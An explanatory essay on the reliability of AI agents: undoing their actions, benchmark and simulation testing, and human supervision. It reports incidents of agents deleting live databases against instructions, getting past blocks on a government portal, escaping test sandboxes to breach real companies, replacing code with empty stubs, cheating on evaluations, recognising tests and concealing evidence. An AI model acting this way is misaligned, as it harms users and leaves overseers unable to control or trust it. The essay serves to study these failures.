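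A tool-by-tool review also suggests that actions in software are harder to undo than they first appear. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through a common connection standard, and 333 of them change nothing. They rated 31 of the other 203 as fully restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover from and 115, or 57%, as irreversible.

Those ratings are drafts made with AI help, and they are generally based on the broadest effect a tool can have. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system proposed, he agreed with 75 and made 67 more severe. The count shows that an agent with a typical set of tools can take many irreversible actions, but not how often agents take them, because it gives a rarely used tool the same weight as one that agents use all day.

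### How undo works

Version control is the most familiar form of undo. In Git, the system most programmers use, an agent can work on a branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main version. Each time the agent commits its work, Git records the state of the files. A person or a set of tests then compares the branch with the main version and accepts or discards the changes. If a fault turns up later, a programmer can add a new commit that reverses the faulty one.

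An agent's mistake gets harder to undo once other people build on it. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had a second writer change another paragraph, and then tried to remove the agent's edit. Restoring the old file erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the original with both sets of changes removed only the agent's edit, but it left the decision to a person when the agent and the second writer had changed the same line. Git had a similar problem when a colleague committed work after the agent did. Going back one commit removed the colleague's work from the current version and kept the agent's.

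A company can keep some of an agent's mistakes out of the live system by having the agent work on a duplicate, called a staging copy, and applying the changes only after checking the result there. A copy also lets people inspect an old version before restoring it. Neon, which supplies databases to the coding platform Replit, creates a branch of a user's database as it stood at a chosen moment. Replit loads the code from the same moment and connects it to the branch, so the user can try the old version without touching live data.

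Within a single database, a transaction groups several changes so that all of them take effect or none do. Software can check the changes before it commits them or rolls them back, but it can't roll them back after committing. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that committed every update before it replied, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel. They could restore the old values only because they had saved them first.

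No single transaction covers separate systems such as an airline's, a hotel's and a bank's, so engineers pair each action with another that compensates for it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a hire car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* describes two agent systems that work this way. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the work, while STRATUS uses a separate undo agent that keeps a list of every action so far. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) doesn't use a language model for the repair, on the grounds that model-based planning is expensive and prone to making things up. Its software logs each action and, when a task can't be finished, runs the paired compensations in reverse order.

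Replit's checkpoints save the agent's state as well as its work. Each one contains the code, the project's files, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*. Rolling back resets all of these, including the agent's memory. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, a rollback does not change the live database, which has its own backups and a separate process for restoring it to an earlier point.

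An agent reset to a point before it made a payment may make the payment again, or repeat its original mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs they examined. In another 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

A system can also delay an action that nobody could otherwise reverse. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, gives customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion, so a mistaken one can be undone if someone notices it in time. A car can't delay a steering command long enough for someone to review it.

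The last mechanism lets the agent act freely when an action is reversible and has it ask a person when it isn't. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two sets of benchmark tasks to estimate how often it would interrupt an agent. Under their rule, the agent asks before taking compensable, hard-to-recover or irreversible actions. An agent that has read data also asks before using a tool that could send data to an unapproved outside destination.

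Under the full rule, the agent would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 ordinary runs, or about once in every five tool calls. Under a crude rule that required approval for every change, it would have asked 1,895 times, so sorting the actions by class did not reduce the number of requests. Requiring approval only for high-severity actions would have cut the number to 1,087. The recordings also included runs in which attackers had planted instructions for the agent. Of the 29 harmful actions that the researchers could trace to those instructions, the high-severity rule would have paused 9, the crude rule 18 and the full rule all 29. The full rule would have paused more than the crude one only because it treated web visits as possible leaks.

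The recordings suggest that if agents need approval only for irreversible actions, people will still face constant requests in some kinds of work. They will get fewer requests from an agent that edits code on a branch all day and asks once, before release. The recordings can't show whether people would have made good decisions when asked.

Agent researchers have so far paid little attention to undoing agents' actions, although databases have been able to reverse changes for decades. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

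### Expected harm

An agent's error rate is only one part of the harm it does. The expected harm from one action is

*H* = *e* × *q* × *C*

where *e* is the chance of an error, *q* is the chance that the error goes unnoticed until nobody can undo it, and *C* is the cost when that happens. Engineers can reduce *H* by making the agent more accurate, by noticing errors sooner or keeping undo available for longer, or by limiting what the agent can damage.

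Suppose two agents each delete 10,000 customer accounts that they judge to be dormant. Permanently deleting an active account costs the company $10,000, and restoring one costs $40 of staff time. The first agent is wrong 5% of the time, but its deletions wait 48 hours while another program checks them against billing records and catches 99% of the errors. The second agent is wrong only 0.5% of the time, but its deletions take effect almost at once, and the company reverses only 40% of the mistaken ones.

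| | Less accurate agent, quick detection | More accurate agent, poor detection |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong deletions | 500 | 50 |
| Noticed in time | 495 | 20 |
| Permanent | 5 | 30 |
| Cost of permanent losses | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of repairs | $19,800 | $800 |
| Total | $69,800 | $300,800 |

The less accurate agent makes ten times as many mistakes but does less than a quarter of the harm. It remains less harmful unless the billing check misses more than about one error in 18. The numbers are invented, but they show why quick detection can substitute for accuracy. A check that catches 99% of errors in time reduces permanent losses as much as a hundredfold cut in the error rate would.

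That check has to come from outside the agent, because agents rarely notice their own errors. For disclosed data, *q* is 1 however quickly anyone notices, so detection can't reduce the harm from that disclosure. As with a collision, only a lower error rate or less harm from each error helps, and Karpathy's argument about nines applies to agents in full. A single loss can also be ruinous even when the average loss is small, so a company may be right to prefer the more accurate agent if one permanent error could close the business.

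### What UndoBench measures

Agents have trouble even when the mistake isn't theirs. Suppose an agent renews a customer's subscription and the payment service takes the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) uses such faults to measure an agent's ability to recover separately from its ability to do a task. The benchmark has 36 workflows in eight areas, including payments, databases, messaging and cloud services, and the researchers reserved 12 for the final tests. They ran each task in pairs under the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault. The recovery rate counts only the pairs in which the agent succeeded without the fault. To count as recovered, an agent has to reach the goal with every required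 effect happening exactly once.

Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks normally. When confirmation of an action went missing, they recovered in 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79.2% of tasks normally but recovered in only 21.5% under a simple retry rule. That rule caused duplicate effects, such as a second charge, in 58.4% of their trials.

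A standard remedy is for the software to attach a key to each request, so that a server that receives the same key twice carries out the request only once. With this method, the commercial models recovered in 33.2% of cases, because only three of the 12 workflows had servers that supported the keys. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12, recovery rose to 97.2% and the duplicates disappeared. Failures fell by a factor of 24, or more than one nine, with no change to the models. However, Wang and colleagues warn that a key made from the original request may fail to match if the agent words its second request differently, which could defeat the method.

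The timing of a fault mattered as much as the method of recovery. Sah and colleagues tested the commercial models on four workflows in which a fault could occur before, during or after a change to the outside system.

| When the fault struck | Try again | Try again with keys, where servers supported them | Check the outside system, then try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 77.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |
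| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 25.9% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43.1% | 46.0% | 75.0% |

Retrying works fairly well if the failed action has not changed anything yet. If the change is complete, checking the outside system before retrying prevents most of the damage. When a fault left that system half changed, even checking solved only one of the four workflows. In that one, the agent could see that a new cloud service already existed, and it then directed traffic to the service. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked further work, and the recovery method could not remove it.

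UndoBench tests a narrow part of the problem. It has only 12 tasks, the services are simulated, and each run contains a single fault. The faults come from the connection or the outside system rather than from the agent's bad judgement, so the results don't show whether an agent would realise that it had charged the wrong customer. The retry rules are part of the software around the model, which may be why the newer models did no better than the small ones. That is encouraging for agents, since a company can fix its servers without waiting for a better model.

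### Two deleted databases

Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025, but the deletion turned out to be reversible. According to Fortune (2025), the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent and had declared a freeze on changes when it wiped the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told him that rollback would not work, but in a post reproduced by LatestLY (2025), Lemkin reported that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work".

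A user who believed the agent's claim might have given up on data that was still there. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knew to challenge such claims. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, none of which required a more accurate model.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, had a narrower escape in April 2026. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task on a staging copy. According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent ran into a problem with a password or key and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume on Railway. The volume held the live database. The agent's instructions forbade destructive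 or irreversible commands without an explicit request.

The staging copy didn't protect the live data because the agent found a way out of it. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of the whole account. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used carried them out at once. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reported, so one command removed both in nine seconds, too quickly for a human reviewer to step in.

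Railway nevertheless recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps separate copies off-site in case of disaster. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and delayed the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab describes the approach as slowing down destructive actions and making recoverable ones fast.

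PocketOS got its data back, but Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours, during which the company tried to rebuild its records by hand. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the deletion was hard to recover from because PocketOS depended on Railway's staff to reverse it. The data survived because there was a copy that the agent's token couldn't reach.

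### The Medicare files and Knight Capital

Backups could not have helped when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines on 18 June 2026, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review had found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

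Australia's government heard nothing from OpenAI until 10 September, twelve weeks later. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that investigators would look into why. With detection that slow, a 48-hour delay or a weekly check would have been useless. But faster detection could not have restored the privacy of what the agent had already accessed.

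Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The harm was small only because the files were fairly unimportant. If the portal had held patient records, the same action would have been just as irreversible and far more harmful. Companies can limit this kind of damage by keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach, which lowers *C* even when nothing can lower *q*.

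Software did irreversible damage without supervision long before language models. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, switched on new software to handle its customers' orders. Staff had installed it on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a reused setting activated old code that no longer registered when an order was complete, so the server kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

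Before the market opened, one of the firm's internal systems sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Once trading went wrong, staff tried to undo the change by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. That activated the old code on those servers too. Exchanges cancelled the trades in only a handful of stocks, because every trade had another party who expected it to stand.

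Knight's staff noticed the problem far sooner than OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare files, yet the firm lost about $10 million for each minute that trading continued. When software acts quickly, the harm from an error depends on how much it does before someone stops it, so an agent's speed can cancel much of the benefit of quick detection. A limit on how much the agent can spend or delete in an hour restores some of that benefit, because it works even when nobody is watching.

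### When can an agent stop safely?

A driverless car can't undo a collision, but it can usually pull over and wait for help when the right action is unclear. The contrast between reversible software and irreversible driving is therefore weaker than it first appears.

Stopping limits further harm but doesn't repair harm already done. It can also cause harm, as when Cruise's car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. An agent can pause at any moment, but pausing can leave an outside system in a state nobody intended.

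The UndoBench results suggest that an agent can stop safely only before it has changed anything, or after it has finished and confirmed a set of changes that belong together. An agent that stops after moving half of a company's customer records to a new database may leave staff unable to tell which version is current. One that has taken money from one account and not yet paid it into another has to finish or reverse the transfer before it stops.

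The Knight Capital case shows that even an urgent stop can leave a lot to clean up. When the trading ended, the firm held about $3.5 billion of stock it had never meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of other stock it didn't own. It then had to close those positions at whatever price the market offered. Stopping was still right, because continuing would have made the losses larger.

A time limit can also stop an agent before its mistake is undone. In the simulated software company described by Wang and colleagues, the agent that had renamed its own account was still waiting for an answer when the run ended after 22 minutes, and nobody had changed the name back. Wang and colleagues note more generally that stopping can keep a system safe while preventing it from finishing its work. An agent that stops whenever it is unsure may therefore be useless even if it does no harm.

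Developers can make it safer to stop an agent mid-task. They can put linked changes inside one transaction, so that an interruption cancels all of them. They can have the software record each outside action before the agent takes it, so that whoever resumes the work knows what to check. They can also leave irreversible steps until last, when every test has passed and a person can approve them together.

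Pausing can also do harm. A paused agent may hold a lock that keeps colleagues out of a file, or leave a faulty change in place while they build on it. Railway allows 48 hours to undo a deletion, so if an agent stops to ask for help 47 hours after a mistaken one, someone has only an hour to respond.

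## Can agents be tested in simulation more easily than cars?

Software work is easier to simulate than driving. A developer can run an agent a thousand times on a copy of a database, restoring the copy after each attempt, and count how often the agent deletes it. Nobody can study collisions that way with cars on real streets. Being able to repeat tests like this should make the later nines of reliability easier for agents to reach and for people to verify. The advantage shrinks when a task depends on other people or outside services. Unlike cars, agents can also cheat on a test, or behave differently because they recognise it, without anyone having programmed them to.

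### The program as its own simulator

A system's simulability is how easily and accurately people can copy the setting in which it will act. A driving simulator has to imitate roads, weather, sensors and other drivers, but a coding agent can be tested on an isolated copy of the same program, files and tools that a company uses in production. The developer can save the starting state, restore it exactly after each attempt and run hundreds of copies at once, while automatic tests score the results.

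METR launches about 1,000 runs each time it evaluates a model. In theory this should take about a day, but it takes at least one or two weeks because the software that runs the tasks breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to review suspicious runs.

Developers can use the same setup to train an agent by reinforcement learning. They give the model a task, such as a program with a known bug, and let it make many separate attempts from the same starting state. Automatic tests score each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the actions in the better attempts more likely. Developers repeat this over many tasks, and the tests can score the attempts far more cheaply than people could. Some methods compare attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt gets the same score.

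This practice also helps with compounding errors. The agent has to carry on from its own mistakes, as driving programs did when Ross, Gordon and Bagnell trained them with DAgger. Unlike those programs, it doesn't need an expert to supply the right action at each step. However, a single pass or fail at the end of a long task doesn't show which of several hundred steps went wrong.

### The Bun port

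A rewrite in May 2026 showed how much agents can do when a thorough set of tests already exists. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused Bun to crash or leak memory. Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the result.

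Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and didn't depend on the language of the program they tested, so they could also run on the Rust version. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. The agents also had a working program to match, whereas a programmer adding a new feature has no earlier version to compare it with.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once over 11 days. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning. Two days after the first full run on Bun's build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with none skipped or deleted. The model's work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's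 public prices. Sumner estimates that the port would otherwise have taken three engineers about a year.

Copying the program took little effort, but disk space limited the number of copies. In an early attempt, the agents had disrupted one another's work. Bun's repository was so large that giving each of the 64 agents its own copy would have filled the disk, so they shared four. Some of Bun's tests started about 10,000 processes or used up all the machine's network connections, and the machine crashed several times.

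The new version passed every test but still had faults. By July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked before the port and then stopped working, and his team had fixed them all. One arose because the agents had copied a necessary step into a check that Rust runs in the debugging version but leaves out of the version users receive, so the code worked only in debugging. Another reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the new limit. Bun's tests evidently included no project that large.

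Those regressions did not prevent wide use. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of Rust source files inside Claude Code and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

After the merge, the team tested the parts of Bun that read code and data files by feeding them automatically generated input 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. Engineers can't look for a car's rare failures on real roads anywhere near that fast.

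Sumner still supervised the port, however. He monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, read much of the code, and changed the agents' instructions when their work went wrong. He didn't have to approve each of the more than a million lines, because tests and reviewing agents checked the code.

### How engineers simulate driving

The simplest kind of driving simulation replays a recording. New software controls the car that made the recording, while everyone else on the road moves exactly as before, so the other drivers can't react to anything the software does differently. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the original did, a recorded car behind may drive straight through it.

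Engineers therefore also use simulated road users that respond to the car. Many of these learn by imitating recorded people, but they drive worse than the people they copy. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, report that the best entries in a 2024 Waymo contest had collision rates of about 4% and left the road 1% to 2% of the time. The recorded people rarely or never collided or left the road. After a simulated crash, engineers have to find out whether the car's software or a badly simulated driver caused it.

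Cornelisse and colleagues instead trained simulated drivers by reinforcement learning, with copies of the same driver controlling the vehicles in each scene. Two billion steps of practice took a day on one graphics processor. In 10,000 unfamiliar scenes, the drivers reached their destinations 99.8% of the time. But each scene lasted only nine seconds, and the drivers crashed about once every 10 kilometres. Americans have a police-recorded crash about once every 800,000 kilometres. Another project, Gigaflow, trained simulated drivers that went between 100,000 and a million kilometres without a crash.

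Driving software can therefore get a great deal of cheap practice too. But realistic simulations are harder to build for cars than for coding agents, and this one left out much of what a real car has to do. It supplied the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, so the software never had to work them out from camera images.

Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator in February that generates the images as well. It uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change as the car acts. Waymo adapted the model from Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which learned from a very large collection of videos. Waymo then trained it to produce readings from lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Engineers can take a recorded drive and change the weather, the road layout or the car's route. They can check whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it gave way.

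They can also create events Waymo's cars may never have encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that traditional simulators are limited by the data companies collect on the road. By February, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, and its software had driven billions of miles in simulation.

Waymo calls the new simulator "hyper-realistic" but doesn't report how often its cars behave on the road as they did in simulation. That would be hard to measure for very rare events. A generated elephant, for example, may look right but move wrongly, and there are few recordings of elephants in traffic to compare it with.

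Simple tests of driving software don't agree closely with more elaborate simulations. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) devised a score that rates a car's planned path against several possible manoeuvres. They compared it with scores from a simulation in which the car's actions affect what happens next. The correlation was 0.59, so each score accounted for only about 35% of the variation in the other. The more common method, measuring how far the planned path is from an expert's, agreed less with the simulation. The comparison did not include real driving, so it doesn't show whether the simulation matches what would happen on a road.

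### How many clean runs prove reliability?

Developers also have to decide how many successful trials are enough, whether the trials happen in a simulator or on a road. If a system fails with probability *f* on each trial, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *f*, a tester needs enough clean trials that a system failing at that rate would have had only a 5% chance of completing them:

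(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3/*f*

So after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Medical researchers use the same rule to set an upper limit on the probability of a side effect that none of the *n* patients in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used this reasoning to show why test drives could not prove driverless cars safe. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20%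 would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Waymo opened its service long before it could have passed such a test. By the end of June 2026, nearly six years after the Phoenix launch, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, still just short of RAND's figure. Most of the evidence for their safety therefore came from carrying the public. Waymo needed far fewer miles to compare its cars with human drivers on injuries, which are much more common than deaths.

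Under the rule, an agent needs about 3,000 clean runs to show 99.9% reliability (*f* = 0.001). The table uses two hours as an agent's time on a task that takes a person eight hours, because METR observes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

| What the tester wants to show with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure | Time needed with 100 cars or agents |
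|---|---|---|
| Cars cause no more deaths than human drivers | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
| Cars cause no more reported injuries than human drivers | 3.9 million miles | About nine weeks |
| Agents succeed at 99% of eight-hour tasks | 299 runs | 6 hours |
| Agents succeed at 99.9% of eight-hour tasks | 2,995 runs | 60 hours |
| Agents succeed at 99.99% of eight-hour tasks | 29,956 runs | 25 days |

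A large company might also be able to afford the computing. An average attempt in SWE-Marathon used 27.2 million tokens, so 3,000 attempts would use about 82 billion. The Bun port used about 79 billion, mostly stored text that the model reread at a discount. If the long runs had a similar mix of tokens and prices, testing for 99.9% reliability would cost roughly as much as the port. The company would have to pay again whenever it changed the model.

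An agent that is exactly 99.9% reliable meets the standard but has only a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 3,000 runs without a failure. An agent that is 99.99% reliable has a 74% chance. If testers allow one failure, they need about 4,740 runs to draw the same conclusion.

The greater difficulty is finding enough different tasks. Running one eight-hour task 3,000 times shows only how reliable the agent is at that task, and agents' failures tend to be concentrated in particular tasks. If an agent passed all 31 of METR's tasks of eight hours or more, we could conclude only that its failure rate on similar tasks was probably below about 9%. Writing 3,000 such tasks would be a huge job, and having people do each one once, to confirm that it was possible and time it, would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person.

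### People, outside services and attackers

Many jobs would be difficult to turn into test tasks, however much money developers spent. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. METR notes that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no such score. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

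A company can test an agent on a copy of its database, but it can't copy its customers. A language model can stand in for a customer, much as a simulated driver stands in for a real one, but it may be more patient or explain the problem more clearly than a real customer would. Drivers can do only a few things at any moment, such as braking or changing lanes, whereas a customer can send an agent almost any message and a colleague can change what she wants halfway through a project.

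Outside services are also hard to simulate. A bank may offer a test version of its payment system, but an agent that works well with the test version may still fail when the real system is slow or its rules change. Simulated services, such as those in UndoBench, fail only in ways their designers thought to include.

Attackers also make the test statistics less reliable. The 3/*n* rule assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases. Suppose an agent obeys a malicious instruction in only one of every 10,000 wordings. Random testing will probably miss that wording, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly, so a low failure rate in testing gives little protection. People have blocked driverless cars with traffic cones, but software attackers can automate their search and use the same trick against every copy of an agent.

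### When the score is wrong

Agents sometimes get a good score without doing the work. During the Bun port, Sumner told the agents to make each part of the code compile. Some replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. He changed the instructions for the reviewing agents, and the problem stopped within hours. Bun's tests would have exposed most of the empty functions later, but in a project with fewer tests they might have gone unnoticed.

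Cheating made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) tested the model in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In some runs the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR usually counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated the results with those runs discarded and with them counted as successes.

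| How METR treated detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Agents' horizons would take about a year and a half to grow that much if they doubled every four months. The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

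METR thinks the wording of the instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so the test may be part of the problem. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for cheating, and then several people check the suspicious runs. That review is one reason a thousand runs take weeks rather than a day.

The 3/*n* rule also gives too low a limit on the failure rate when tests miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who sees no side effects in a trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If an agent's tests miss half of its failures, 3,000 runs with no detected failures show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.2%, not 0.1%. Some agents have deleted data in runs that their tests marked as solved.

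A wrong score does more damage in training than in testing, because reinforcement learning makes whatever behavior scored well more likely. An agent that gets full marks for an empty function learns to write more empty functions. Driving is easier to score, since a simulator can tell whether a car hit something or left the road. Whether the car drove considerately is harder to score, but a mistake there is less likely to hide a dangerous failure.

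### Agents that recognise a test

A test is also less useful if the agent detects it and behaves differently as a result. Cars have done this, but only because people programmed them to. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A language model could detect a test without being programmed to, for instance from an invented company name or an unusually tidy set of files.

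METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, since it cheated openly and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR found this behaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies.

METR would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less than the current one, because it might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the current model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR argues that a test before release can't rule out such evasion, because outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems. METR's independence was also limited because OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although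 METR writes that this did not change its conclusions.

If an agent behaves differently in tests, more clean runs won't solve the problem. Even three thousand would put an upper limit on its failure rate only in situations it takes for tests. Developers can reduce the difference by testing agents on copies of real work, or by letting them work on real systems while people check the results, much as safety drivers supervised test cars.

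### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, tests of OpenAI's models did real damage to another company. During internal cybersecurity evaluations, the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable, unreleased research model. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledges that their actions did not fit the goals they had been given.

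Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the agents had also cooperated through a secret message board. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July.

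OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records, where it found similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that the tests were supposed to run in isolated, fictional environments, but one was set up incorrectly. The incidents involved three models, and each reacted differently when evidence appeared that its targets were real. An agent can therefore not only recognise a test, but also harm real people while working in what it has been told is a fictional setting.

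A simulated car can't hit a real person. A coding agent's test environment runs real software, which makes the test realistic, but the agent could reach real systems through a gap in the barrier around it. Connecting the environment to the internet and live services would make tests more realistic still, but developers would then rely more on the agent behaving well. This is similar to testing a car on public roads, except that a safety driver watches one car, while a developer may have hundreds of agents running at once.

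Failures of isolation can also be too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing 141,006 runs. If each incident involved a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. At that rate, a tester who examined 3,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one.

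## How widely are agents deployed, and who checks their work?

Large companies are deploying agents without first seeing them complete thousands of runs without errors. In a survey from May and June 2026, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion said they were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, compared with 27% a year earlier. People still supervise much of what agents do, but they increasingly check the finished work rather than each step, and sometimes they have another AI system check it.

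### What companies report

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey. Growth in the use of agents came almost entirely from large organisations. Among smaller ones, the share scaling up agents stayed at about 22%. Even for the most common uses, such as IT and knowledge management, only about one organisation in eight had reached the scaling stage.

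The share of respondents who credited AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit was 37%, about the same as a year before, although 80% said AI had made them more productive themselves. The profit question covered all kinds of AI, including chatbots, so the answers don't isolate what agents contributed.

Unreliable agents could explain the flat figure, but there are other possible explanations. About one respondent in five said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the survey, thinks the main limit is increasingly how much change an organisation can absorb. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about slow adoption. The 40% also doesn't measure unattended work, because a company counts as scaling up agents even if it approves everything they do.

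Managers have been too optimistic about the pace, as car executives were. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In 2026, 14% reported that it had, and 39% expected it to in the following year.

### How people supervise Claude

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives more detail on supervision, using two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first covers complete sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. The researchers couldn't join these calls into whole runs. They also couldn't read the records for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them.

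By default, Claude Code requires the user's approval for each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to more than 40%.

The same people interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. They may also have been giving Claude harder tasks, which need more guidance. Many interruptions had little to do with mistakes. In 17% of them, for example, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

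Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January, before shortening somewhat. The increase was gradual, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users' habits mattered as well as Claude's abilities.

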